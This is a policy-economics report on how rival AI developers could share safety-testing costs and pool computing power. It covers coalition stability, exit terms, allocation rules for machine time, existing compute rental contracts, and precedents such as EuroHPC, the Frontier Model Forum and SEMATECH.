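Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models parties that can repeatedly sign and end binding agreements and can add a wider agreement on top of earlier ones. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to it. In one version of the model, ending an agreement also requires everyone's consent. In the other, which is closer to most treaties and commercial contracts, any single member can end it.

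Heitzig proves that an agreement among all the parties lasts once they reach it, even if any one of them could end it. If one party, A, ended the full agreement, it would either return to its position before signing, which it chose to leave, or also break up a smaller agreement that it could have ended earlier. If A had preferred either result, it would not have signed. This argument assumes that A's alternatives stay the same, so it does not apply if A learns from the pool how to test alone for $45 million.

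Whether the parties reach a full agreement in the first place is a harder question. Heitzig proves that they do in several cases:

- **Impatient parties.** They care little enough about the future, and every agreement benefits its signatories as a group.
- **Three parties.** If one member can end an agreement, the proof also rules out certain exact ties between a party's options.
- **Small distributional stakes.** Every party prefers even its worst full agreement to its best partial one. The proof is complete if ending an agreement requires unanimity, but a gap remains if one member can end it.
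- **Sharing long-term gains.** The parties divide the gains they expect over the whole future instead of the current year's gains, and no agreement leaves its signatories worse off as a group in the long run.

In other cases, the parties might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever. Whether this can happen is an open question, because a four-party example from an earlier version of the model does not work in the current one. A full agreement is harder to guarantee when the parties are patient, since a patient party loses little by waiting another round for a better share.

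The three-party result applies even if joint testing costs A, B and C $109 million. At that cost the core is empty, and C could lure A away from B if it were free to make a better offer. C cannot do so in Heitzig's model because a fixed rule divides the gains from each agreement. A would also have to end its deal with B before signing one with C. The result is therefore weak evidence about developers that can outbid one another for partners.

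Heitzig also does not analyze what happens if one member leaves and the rest carry on, as B and C probably would without A. The result applies to a charter that dissolves the whole pool when anyone leaves. Under such a charter, one member's financial trouble could end a useful institution.

Two other assumptions in the model matter for AI developers. The first is that side payments are unlimited, so the parties can always compensate anyone that would lose from full cooperation. If payments were limited, they might settle permanently for a partial agreement. The second is that there is no private information, no mistakes and no change in circumstances, so no party can get stuck in an agreement it would be better off leaving.

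Heitzig suggests that software agents negotiating for their owners should be able to leave only with the other members' consent. The agents could place deposits in escrow with a third party, or post bonds that they lose if they leave. Developers could do the same. But Heitzig warns that full cooperation may be efficient for the members and still amount to a cartel from everyone else's point of view. A deposit that developers lose if they stop paying for tests is easier to defend than one they lose for releasing a model early.

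### Which exit terms to choose

The table shows how five terms would work if A could test alone for $45 million and wanted to leave.

| Term | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One year's notice | B and C avoid $10.2 million in extra costs for that year | A has little reason to cooperate while it waits |
| Exit fee of $10.2 million | Pays B and C's extra costs for one year | The others have to collect it from a former member |
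| Deposit of $10.2 million | Pays the same costs from money already set aside | Ties up cash from the day A joins |
| Continuing confidentiality | Stops A from revealing rivals' secrets or private test questions | A's staff still remember what they learned |
| Renegotiation every three years | Gives members a chance to adjust A's bill before it leaves | Members may invest less as the date approaches |

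A notice period is the cheapest protection. Staying another year costs A only $1.2 million and gives B and C time to replace its contribution. An exit fee makes more sense for costs that last beyond the notice period. Suppose the three developers share a five-year lease at $12 million a year. A member that leaves after two years could owe its $4 million share for each of the three remaining years, or $12 million. The fee would fall to $8 million for leaving after three years and $4 million after four. This schedule is easy to explain, and it does not charge a member for costs that its departure leaves unchanged.

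Deposits are harder on small companies. A flat deposit of $10.2 million would equal almost half of C's annual bill but less than a quarter of A's. The pool could pay interest on deposits and scale them to members' bills.

Confidentiality duties have to continue after a member leaves, because otherwise a developer could join, learn how its rivals' safeguards fail, and leave. These duties can also affect whether leaving saves money. If A had to stop using the pool's private tests and spend $3 million a year replacing them, testing outside the pool would cost it $48 million, so it would stay. That may seem harsh, since A helped pay for the tests. The pool could let former members keep using the tests on their own models, but then A could still credibly threaten to leave. A ban on hiring evaluators or joining another pool would go well beyond protecting secrets and would be harder to defend under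 competition law.

### Who could enforce a promise to stay?

Courts can enforce terms they can check, such as notice periods and fees. US courts generally uphold an agreed payment for breaking a contract if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a penalty. Members would therefore be wise to record how they calculated an exit fee and to treat it as the price of a right to leave. A court would seldom order a developer to keep working with its rivals, and could do little about a member that stayed but sent poor testers.

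If a government required every frontier developer to have its models tested, no developer could avoid testing by leaving the pool. But A could still leave if the government accepted A's own $45 million program. To keep A in, the government would have to require membership or accept only the pool's tests, and either choice would give the pool more power over its members.

Developers that expect to deal with each other again have a further reason to keep their promises. Averell Schmidt studied treaties registered with the United Nations and found that when a country leaves one, the other members ratify 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. Schmidt argues that leaving damages relations with the treaty's other members in particular, which helps explain why countries react so differently to the same withdrawal. A penalty of that size would not stop a country with much to gain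 from leaving, but it might matter more to an AI developer, which has few possible partners and may rent computing power from one of them.

A new chief executive inherits the company's contracts but may not feel bound by a predecessor's informal promises. If another company buys a member, the new owner may have its own testing program or weaker security. The charter could require the buyer to take over the member's obligations and let the other members suspend access until they have checked the buyer's security.

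A promise to stay is harder to enforce when a member is in financial trouble. A bankrupt US company can often abandon a continuing contract, leaving its partners to claim damages alongside its other creditors. A deposit held by a third party protects them better than an exit fee the company may never pay, although a bankruptcy court might still have to decide who owns the deposit.

A company's interests can also change while it is doing well. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), described renting out some computing capacity and using the rest for its own products, including a model then in training. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies, and Musk was sidelining some of its own AI projects. The short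 term SpaceX requested in May had let it take back its machines quickly, but six months later the same right to leave also put much of its income at risk.

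## How does pooling computing power change the bargain?

SpaceX's contracts let other developers use its machines for a monthly fee. Members of a compute pool would share one another's machines, so they would have to agree on whose jobs run first when there aren't enough machines for everyone, as well as on admission, fees and exit.

### Where the savings come from

Members may pay less by buying together. Suppliers often give discounts on large orders, and one big site needs fewer guards and technicians per chip than four small ones. But frontier developers already buy in bulk. In September 2026, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A joint order would probably save Anthropic a smaller percentage than it would save a startup.

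Pooling can also reduce the time that machines sit idle. Suppose two developers each train a large model for five months of the year on 200 megawatts of computing. Developers measure data centers by electrical power, which limits how many chips a site can run. The two need 400 megawatts if each builds its own site, but only 200 if they share one and train at different times. However, both may want to train first.

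The same machines can also suit one developer better than another. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead of using it for its own model, Grok.

The remaining saving comes from averaging uneven demand. Suppose developers A, B, C and D each use 100 megawatts on average. The standard deviation of each developer's demand, which measures how far it swings around the average, is 30 megawatts. If each developer works alone and holds two standard deviations in reserve, it needs 100 + 2 × 30 = 160 megawatts, and the four need 640 megawatts in total.

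In a pool, one developer's busy day may fall on another's quiet day, so they can share spare machines. With *n* identical members, the pool needs

*n*μ + 2σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ) megawatts,

where μ is average demand, σ is the standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between any two members' demand. The correlation is 0 if their demands are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The table shows the results for four members, in megawatts.

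| Correlation | Spare capacity | Total capacity | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 120 | 520 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 159 | 559 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 190 | 590 | 50 |
| 1 | 240 | 640 | 0 |

If a megawatt of equipped data center costs $10 million a year, the pool saves $1.2 billion a year when demands are independent and about $500 million when their correlation is 0.5.

### Do rivals need machines at the same time?

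Developers with customers in the same places tend to be busy at the same hours. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic counted usage between 1pm and 7pm GMT more heavily against subscribers' limits. Demand seems to be highest then because Europeans and Americans are both at work. Another developer with customers in the same places would have little spare computing power to lend Anthropic during those hours.

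Slower swings in demand can coincide too. Anthropic and Google both turned to SpaceX for capacity within about a month in 2026. Google called its deal "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). But SpaceX had spare machines in the same weeks, so developers' needs are not perfectly correlated. For serving customers, which is harder to move to quiet hours than training, assuming a correlation of 0.5 seems safer than assuming 0.

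Correlation also affects how many members a pool should have. If demands are independent, adding a fifth member lets each of the other four hold 3.2 megawatts less in reserve, which saves each about $32 million a year. At a correlation of 0.5, each saves only about $10 million a year, which could easily be less than the cost of letting another rival near the machines.

A developer that is busy at different hours from the other members has a strong claim to a discount. Suppose A, B and C's demands have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, while D sells mainly in Asia and its demand is independent of theirs. A, B and C would together need 147 megawatts of spare capacity. Adding D raises that by only 12, to 159, although D would need 60 alone. The members could charge each developer according to how much its demand moves with the pool's total demand. D would then pay for 23 megawatts of spare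 capacity, and A, B and C would pay for 45 each, which is less than the 49 each they would need without D.

Developers can also buy capacity at short notice instead of holding a reserve, but they pay extra for it. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company's filing describes this as costing "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. A shared reserve is worth more when that premium is larger.

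### Who waits when everyone is busy?

If demand follows a bell curve, a developer or a pool with two standard deviations in reserve runs short about 2.3% of the time, or 200 hours a year. During those hours, the shortage averages 11 megawatts for a developer working alone and 22 megawatts for a pool of four independent members. If the members split the pool's shortage equally, each loses about 6 megawatts, so they are better off in the pool. They may still disagree about whether an equal split is right.

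Suppose each of the four wants 150 megawatts in the same hour and the pool has 520, so they are 80 short. A and B are serving customers and lose $4,000 for each megawatt they give up for that hour. C and D are training models that can wait, and lose $1,000 per megawatt. If everyone gives up 20 megawatts, the four lose $200,000 in total. If only C and D cut back, by 40 megawatts each, the total loss is $80,000.

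C and D will want something in return, such as a lower annual fee. A developer that accepts a low place in the queue should pay less than one that insists on going first, so the members cannot agree on cost shares until they have agreed on priority. They also need a way to check which members are serving customers, because otherwise every member would call its work urgent.

### Four ways to divide machine time

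The simplest rule gives each member a fixed right to a quarter of the pool, or 130 megawatts. Members can plan around it, and nobody has to reveal why it needs a machine. But if members cannot use one another's idle capacity, they lose the benefit of averaging. Each has only one standard deviation in reserve, so it runs short about 16% of the time instead of 2.3%. A member that pays the same whether or not its machines are busy also has little reason to release them.

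Charging members for use discourages waste, but it also raises the others' bills when one member uses less. A 520-megawatt pool costs $5.2 billion a year. If members use 400 megawatts on average, they pay $13 million for each megawatt they use. If D then halves its use, the rate rises to $14.9 million, and A, B and C each pay about $190 million more.

A flat charge also doesn't reflect how much spare capacity each member requires. If the four demands are independent but D's swings are twice as large as the others', the pool needs 559 megawatts, and every member pays about $1.40 billion because their average use is the same. A, B and C could run their own pool for $1.35 billion each, so this division is outside the core. With a higher price at busy times, D would pay more and have a reason to spread out its work.

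Members could instead hold fixed rights and sell hours they do not need. In the busy hour above, A might pay C $2,500 a megawatt for 20 megawatts of C's allowance. A would pay $50,000 to avoid losing $80,000, and C would receive $50,000 for giving up work worth $20,000, so each would be $30,000 better off. Even owners would then see what it costs them to leave a machine idle. SpaceX's rentals have had a similar effect inside the company, where Musk warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" could get them fired, Udinmwen reports.

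With only four traders, though, C might refuse to sell the week A launches a product. A and C may also hide what an hour is worth to them and miss a worthwhile trade, like the buyer and seller of the laboratory. Trades can reveal a developer's plans, since a rival that suddenly buys thousands of hours is probably about to train a large model. An independent broker could match orders without naming the parties.

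In an auction, the pool sells scarce hours to the highest bidders. Here C and D would set the price at $1,000 a megawatt, because they are left short of capacity. If the pool refunds the proceeds in proportion to capacity rights, A and B each pay a net $20,000 for the hour, and C and D each receive a net $20,000. Auctions work quickly and reward members that can wait, but a rich developer could outbid a small one just to delay the small one's next model. Limiting how much one member can buy would reduce that risk but would also block some efficient purchases.

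A mixed rule may suit rival developers best. Each could have a guaranteed 100 megawatts for work that cannot wait, and the pool could auction the other 120. The guarantees should not be too generous. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (Patanè, 2026) models companies that share computing capacity with a network operator. In this model, a company with a guaranteed minimum can take so much capacity from more valuable work that its Shapley payoff is negative.

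Patanè's model separates owning machines from using them. A company can suspend its service for a day and keep its ownership share, which depends on what it originally invested. In a three-year simulation of five services, letting companies join and drop out daily produced 12.4% more value than keeping everyone in. Daily changes could do worse than fixed membership when capacity was abundant, so they are most useful when machines are scarce. The simulated services had invented demand and did not compete with one another as AI developers do.

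### Paying with chips, power and people

A member that offers equipment or staff instead of cash will want a high valuation, but the original price is a poor guide to what the contribution is worth. Suppose D offers two-year-old chips. After electricity and building costs, a megawatt of them does work worth $4 million a year. A megawatt of new chips does work worth $12 million a year and costs $7 million a year to buy, leaving $5 million. If the site has spare power, D's chips add $4 million a year per megawatt. If power is scarce, they replace new chips that would have added $5 million, so the pool loses $1 million a year for every megawatt of old chips it accepts.

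Members can check the value of contributions against rental prices, but only if the equipment is comparable. Google's contract with SpaceX works out at about $8,400 a month for each graphics processor, the main type of AI chip. Anthropic's original contract works out at only about $3,800, based on the roughly 325,000 processors reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a Chinese news report. The two contracts may cover different chip models and different amounts of other equipment, so counting processors would be a bad way to measure contributions. Prices can also fall quickly. *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (Shaw, 2026) was reporting price cuts and worries about a chip glut by December 4. A pool should therefore revalue equipment every year or so instead of crediting it forever at its price on arrival.

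A power contract may be worth far more than its discount. If D can buy 100 megawatts at $30 per megawatt-hour below the market price, the contract saves the pool about $26 million a year. If it also lets the pool switch on 100 megawatts of new chips a year earlier, that adds $500 million at the figures above. D could reasonably ask for a share of that gain only if the others could not have found power elsewhere as soon.

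Engineers are harder to value because the pool cannot tell from salaries who is good. The pool could choose the engineers it wants, credit their employers at an agreed daily rate and send back anyone it does not need. It should probably give no credit for staff who mainly look after their own employer's work.

The members could ask D to name a value for its chips and other equipment, then choose between taking the equipment at that value and taking the same amount in cash. If D values chips worth $200 million at $300 million, they will take the cash. This discourages exaggeration but is hard on a small developer that offered equipment because it had no cash.

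### How EuroHPC and LUMI share machines

European governments already pool computing power. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU partnership, buys supercomputers with participating countries. The EU's share of access time is "directly proportional" to its financial contribution, according to slides from ENCCS (2021), a Swedish supercomputing center. PRACE, a European research computing partnership, puts that share at 35% to 50% of each machine.

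According to LUMI's *Resource allocation*, EuroHPC has half of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and a consortium of countries has the other half. Each country's share of the consortium's half depends on how much it paid, and each distributes its time under its own national rules. EuroHPC awards its half through expert review of applications. Up to 20% of that half, or a tenth of the whole machine, is available to companies, and those in consortium countries can also apply for national time.

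Countries are using a similar partnership to build LUMI-AI, a successor to LUMI designed for AI. Norway is paying €20.4 million towards it and is one of six partner countries in a wider program with a budget of more than €612 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). Norway's share will provide more computing power and storage than all of Olivia, the country's most powerful supercomputer. This suggests that small buyers gain a lot by joining, although some of the gain may come from LUMI-AI's newer chips and EU funding.

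Access in proportion to payment is easy to explain and leaves little room for free-riding, because a country that pays nothing gets no national share. It determines how much computing time each member gets over a year, but not when each member can use it. EuroHPC deals with that partly by making users apply in advance, which may work for a physicist but not for a developer whose chatbot is overloaded. In 2026, applicants for its largest allocations can wait up to six months for a decision, and applicants for its AI and collaborative projects up to one month, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

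Private companies could adopt the same structure. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, the European Commission's 2020 proposal for EuroHPC defined a hosting consortium as either a group of countries or "a consortium of private partners" sharing the costs of buying and running a machine. Rival developers would still need a faster way to allocate computing time when demand peaks.

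### Renting from a competitor

AI developers have so far mostly rented machines from rivals. OpenAI arranged to use Google's cloud in 2025, and Anthropic now rents from four companies that also build AI models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms in Anthropic's stock market filing. The table also includes Google's contract with SpaceX.

| Renter | Supplier | Payment | How the contract can end |
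|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Serious breach by the supplier; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered capacity |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side from early 2027 |
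| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month until June 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side from 2027 |

The New York Times later reported that Google's payments were lower, at roughly $800 million a month (Faisal, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, 2026). In July, Anthropic and Meta were also reportedly discussing a $10 billion data center lease (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal*, 2026).

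In each of these contracts, one company supplies the capacity and another pays for it. The renter gets no vote on what the supplier builds next and no share of its other machines. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum even if it uses less, whereas members of a pool could use one another's spare hours. The supplier may still save money by averaging demand across its customers, but it decides whether to pass on the saving.

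Leases have advantages too. The parties need to agree on only one price, and the renter can insist on a delivery date. Google could have ended its SpaceX deal if the chips had not arrived by September 30, after a one-month grace period. A pool could copy that clause by crediting members for machines only from the day the machines work.

OpenAI's Stargate project is closer to joint investment. KSL reports that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX expect to share the costs of the $500 billion plan. But OpenAI is the only frontier developer among them, so the partners do not have to decide which competing model gets the machines.

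### Depending on a rival's hardware

A supplier that also competes with its customer may have reasons to treat that customer badly. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if suppliers cut back its computing power or raised the price. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

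The cost of moving gives SpaceX some bargaining power over Anthropic, a form of the hold-up problem. Suppose moving would cost $4 billion, two years remain on the original $1.25 billion-a-month contract, and other suppliers charge the same. SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid more. Anthropic would spend less by paying up to $167 million more a month, or about 13%, than by moving.

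SpaceX also depends on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Musk has promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), but the revenue SpaceX would lose probably protects Anthropic more than the promise does. That protection is weaker if SpaceX can easily find another tenant or use the machines itself. When reports suggested in November that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back.

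Pool members could spread the risk by each hosting some of the machines. If A cut off B's access to the machines at A's site, B could do the same to A. This arrangement works badly if one member hosts nearly everything. In Patanè's model, no group can produce anything without the operator that controls the equipment, so the operator can demand a large share of the gains. Members that keep all their chips in D's building should agree beforehand on D's fee and on who may enter to remove the chips.

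### Keeping models secret on shared machines

Contracts can settle who owns a model, but they do not physically prevent copying. Google keeps the rights to its models and data under its deal with SpaceX, according to the text of SpaceX's filing reposted by SmokingJoe (2026) in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. A developer must still trust the people who control the building and the software that assigns the machines. The most valuable secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

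A pool can give each member separate machines in a locked area. This is safer, but it keeps members from sharing spare capacity, which pooling was meant to allow. If machines move between members every hour, the pool gets nearly the full benefit of averaging demand across members, but it must properly clear each machine before every move and protect several rivals' models from the same intruder. Members could compromise by keeping their most sensitive training on separate machines and sharing only those that serve released models. This would save less, because much of the demand on the shared machines would peak at the same hours.

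### Would a pool speed up dangerous capabilities?

Developers could spend a pool's savings on more computing. If the four developers kept all 640 megawatts instead of cutting back to 520, each could do 23% more computing with the same proportional reserve. At a correlation of 0.5, the gain would be about 9%. The pool could also let one member borrow nearly all of its capacity for a single training run, so a developer with 160 megawatts of its own might train on 520.

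The SpaceX rentals show that sharing can increase the use of existing machines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 to "substantially" increase its computing resources and let it raise customers' usage limits. Serving more customers is less worrying than training a more dangerous model, but a developer that rents machines to serve customers can free its own for training. SpaceX, however, has sidelined some of its own AI work while renting out capacity, so the net effect on capabilities is hard to judge.

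A charter could restrict the pool to evaluations and safety research, or cap the size of any training run. But members could still run other work on the machines they no longer need for testing. A cap on each member's total computing would close that gap, but it would also restrict output, which is much harder to defend under competition law.

Some proposals for a joint international AI project would address the problem by banning competing projects. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that only one institution be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively and share its benefits equitably. That leaves the hardest bargaining unresolved, since countries could pay according to national income, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN, or according to use, as in the satellite consortium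 Intelsat. A rule for sharing benefits also differs from a right to use the computers. A country might accept a small share of the computing if it were sure of receiving the resulting medicines, but a company that had given up its own models would want to know exactly what it could use and sell.

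## What have existing consortia charged, and why did members leave?

Leading AI developers pay dues to the Frontier Model Forum, which costs far less than the pools in the earlier examples because it does not run a testing facility. Most evidence on larger bills and why members leave comes from older consortia in chipmaking, physics and satellites.

### Joining the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board with one representative from each founder, plus one each from Amazon and Meta. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety, and intend to contribute. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a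 developer a few months behind the leaders could still qualify.

The safety condition leaves more room for judgment. According to its *Membership* page in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum asked applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, to publish guidelines for managing those risks, and to support outside evaluations. Applicants also needed a review process that could delay or suspend a release. The public documents do not show how many developers have applied or whether the Forum has refused any, so outsiders cannot check whether it applies these conditions evenly.

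The Forum reported $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024, according to a copy of its tax filing on the website Siviq, and spent about half of that. Its annual report gives revenue of $3 million for the following year. Neither document shows what any member was charged. Equal dues of $500,000 are a reasonable guess, because the Forum grew from four members to six and was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of the first year, but other divisions would also fit both totals.

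Even if the Forum charges equal dues, that is little reason to expect A, B and C to split their $96 million bill equally, because $500,000 is a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

Each voting member appoints one director, so votes are equal. The exit terms are mostly unknown. Under the 2024 membership page, members had to support the Frontier Model Forum financially for at least three years, but the page gave no notice period or charge for leaving early. The founders passed the three-year mark in 2026. All four, along with Amazon, supplied statements for the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* late that year, so they were evidently still taking part.

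### What Forum members fund and exchange

The founders also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research program whose other backers include Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report does not show how much each company gave. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second round in November 2025. The nonprofit that managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over management.

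One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that checks whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Regulators, academics and companies' safety teams can all use it, even if their company gave nothing. Philanthropic funding makes this free-riding less of a problem for the companies that do pay, but it doesn't show that they would have refused to cover the whole cost.

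The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to exchange three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and signs that a model has gained a dangerous ability. Members contribute information instead of money, so a member could free-ride by reporting little of what it finds. The public description mentions no quota or penalty. The exchange gives developers a reason to join that the Forum's published reports do not.

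### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Several US technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss the ethics of AI. Its broad membership includes nonprofits. The search company Baidu became its first Chinese member in 2018 but left in 2020, citing the cost of membership and recent financial pressures, Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to IndiaAI.

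*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* also reports that Baidu blamed high fees. But Baidu's revenue was about $15 billion in 2019, so even a $1 million fee would have been less than 0.01% of revenue. Relations between the US and China were worsening at the time, and a company that hopes to rejoin has good reason to blame its budget instead of its partners. The fee may still have mattered if Baidu had come to expect almost nothing from membership. Baidu's departure is therefore weak evidence of whether the fee was too high for other companies.

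### Who could afford SEMATECH?

The best-documented consortium of rivals is SEMATECH, formed in 1987 by 14 US chipmakers that were losing sales to Japanese competitors and wanted to improve their manufacturing methods. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The table applies this rule to companies of different sizes.

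| Annual chip sales ($ million) | Dues ($ million) | Dues as a share of sales |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.3% |

Without the cap, a company with $5 billion in sales would have paid $50 million a year, half of what all the members together were supposed to contribute. It might have done better running its own program. The fee schedule alone can't show whether the cap kept the largest companies in, as the core requires, or simply reflected their influence when the members wrote the rules.

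SEMATECH's minimum fee of $1 million a year deterred small companies. In 1992, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said they had stayed out mainly because they were relatively small and could not afford the fee, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical employees, for 6 to 30 months each. Executives at small companies told critics that they could not spare their best engineers for that long.

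GAO was unsure whether lower dues would attract small companies. It suggested offering them an associate membership with access to parts of the program. Four of the ten executives said that information about the research, or access to seminars and technical papers, would help them most.

A more recent semiconductor body tried much lower fees for small companies. Natcast's *NSTC Membership Fees* (2024) set dues for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a US research consortium, in bands based on revenue. In one membership class, listed fees went up to $5,000 for companies with revenue under $10 million and up to $2 million for those in the band just below $50 billion. Small companies still paid a larger percentage of revenue than big ones, but $5,000 is unlikely to stop a chipmaker from joining. The schedule had little time to work because the Commerce Department moved to take back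 Natcast's federal funding in 2025.

SEMATECH limited membership to US-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese applicant with US operations. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi's US subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) identifies it as NEC. A separate association of 138 manufacturing equipment suppliers held one voting seat on SEMATECH's board.

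The US government matched members' contributions and could pay no more than half of the research costs. It put in $848 million in total and the members put in $863 million, according to SEMATECH (1997). In effect, each dollar of dues bought two dollars of research, which made membership attractive to companies that would not have joined at full cost. The Defense Department agency that managed the grant attended board meetings but had no vote.

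### Why three chipmakers left

Members could leave SEMATECH with two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris did the same a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from its original aim of developing better ways to make chips and was giving the money to equipment companies instead. Projects with equipment makers took less than $30 million of the budget in 1989 but about $130 million in 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that such projects would take more than 60% of that year's spending.

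The remaining members made the change because an internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. But a company that had joined to improve its own production line was now paying to support another industry. No contract written in 1987 could have settled what SEMATECH should research in 1991, so each member had to accept the board's choice or leave.

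The dues formula may have made the dispute worse. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris were mid-sized chipmakers whose dues fell between the minimum and the cap, so they paid the full 1%. The largest members paid a lower percentage and were reputed to have more say over the research. However, none of the three companies is reported to have complained about this.

Leaving also meant giving up less from about the same time. SEMATECH had originally made equipment makers wait a year before selling products developed with its help to non-members. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. After that, members could get new equipment only six to nine months before anyone else. A company that left in 1992 could therefore expect to wait a fairly short time before buying much of what its dues had helped develop. The free-riding models predict departures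 in these conditions, but with only three cases, the timing could be a coincidence.

Motorola later used the exit clause to bargain. In 1998, it gave notice that it would leave in two years unless SEMATECH's research moved closer to Motorola's interests, as Tech Monitor reported. Motorola was paying $20 million a year and had 20 staff at the site, so SEMATECH had reason to take the threat seriously. The long notice period protected the other members, but it also gave Motorola time to push for changes before it had to leave.

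Other companies left because they were short of money. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and LG pulled out of a related project on larger silicon wafers, and one of the project's managers told Semiconductor Digest that they would have taken part if not for their financial difficulties. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists ten more withdrawals from SEMATECH, including Qualcomm and LSI. LSI had also left in 1992, so it must have rejoined before this later withdrawal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers these notices, doesn't require them to include reasons.

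### Did SEMATECH save its members money?

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of why companies joined SEMATECH. Members would have spent more on research overall if they joined to commit one another to research that would benefit the whole industry, and less if they joined to avoid doing the same work 14 times.

Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at 71 US companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's founders. After allowing for each company's usual spending, its age and conditions in the industry, they found that membership reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8% of sales. For the members in the sample, that was a reduction of about $300 million in 1991, with their dues counted as spending. If SEMATECH had mainly committed members to extra research, their spending could have risen by up to $100 million, their combined contribution. Irwin and Klenow concluded that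 members had mostly saved money by sharing work.

Members' returns on sales also rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to non-members', more than the saving on research can explain. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment or productivity and warned that trade policy and exchange rates had also helped US chipmakers during these years.

Flamm and Wang rechecked the study and found serious mistakes. Two sets of results were swapped in the published tables. An estimate that appeared as a reduction of about 1% should have been almost zero, while one that gave more weight to larger companies still showed a reduction of about 1.5%. Twelve of the study's 71 companies did not make or design chips. Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the results became less precise and varied with the companies and period chosen. They thought the data suggested that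 members had cut their spending somewhat, but they were not very confident about the size of the cut.

They also questioned the conclusion about sharing. Cheaper early research can make later projects worthwhile, so sharing might lead a company to spend more. Lower spending might also mean that members cut back on useful research, as Katz's model predicts when close competitors coordinate. Spending data cannot distinguish such a cutback from members doing the same research for less money.

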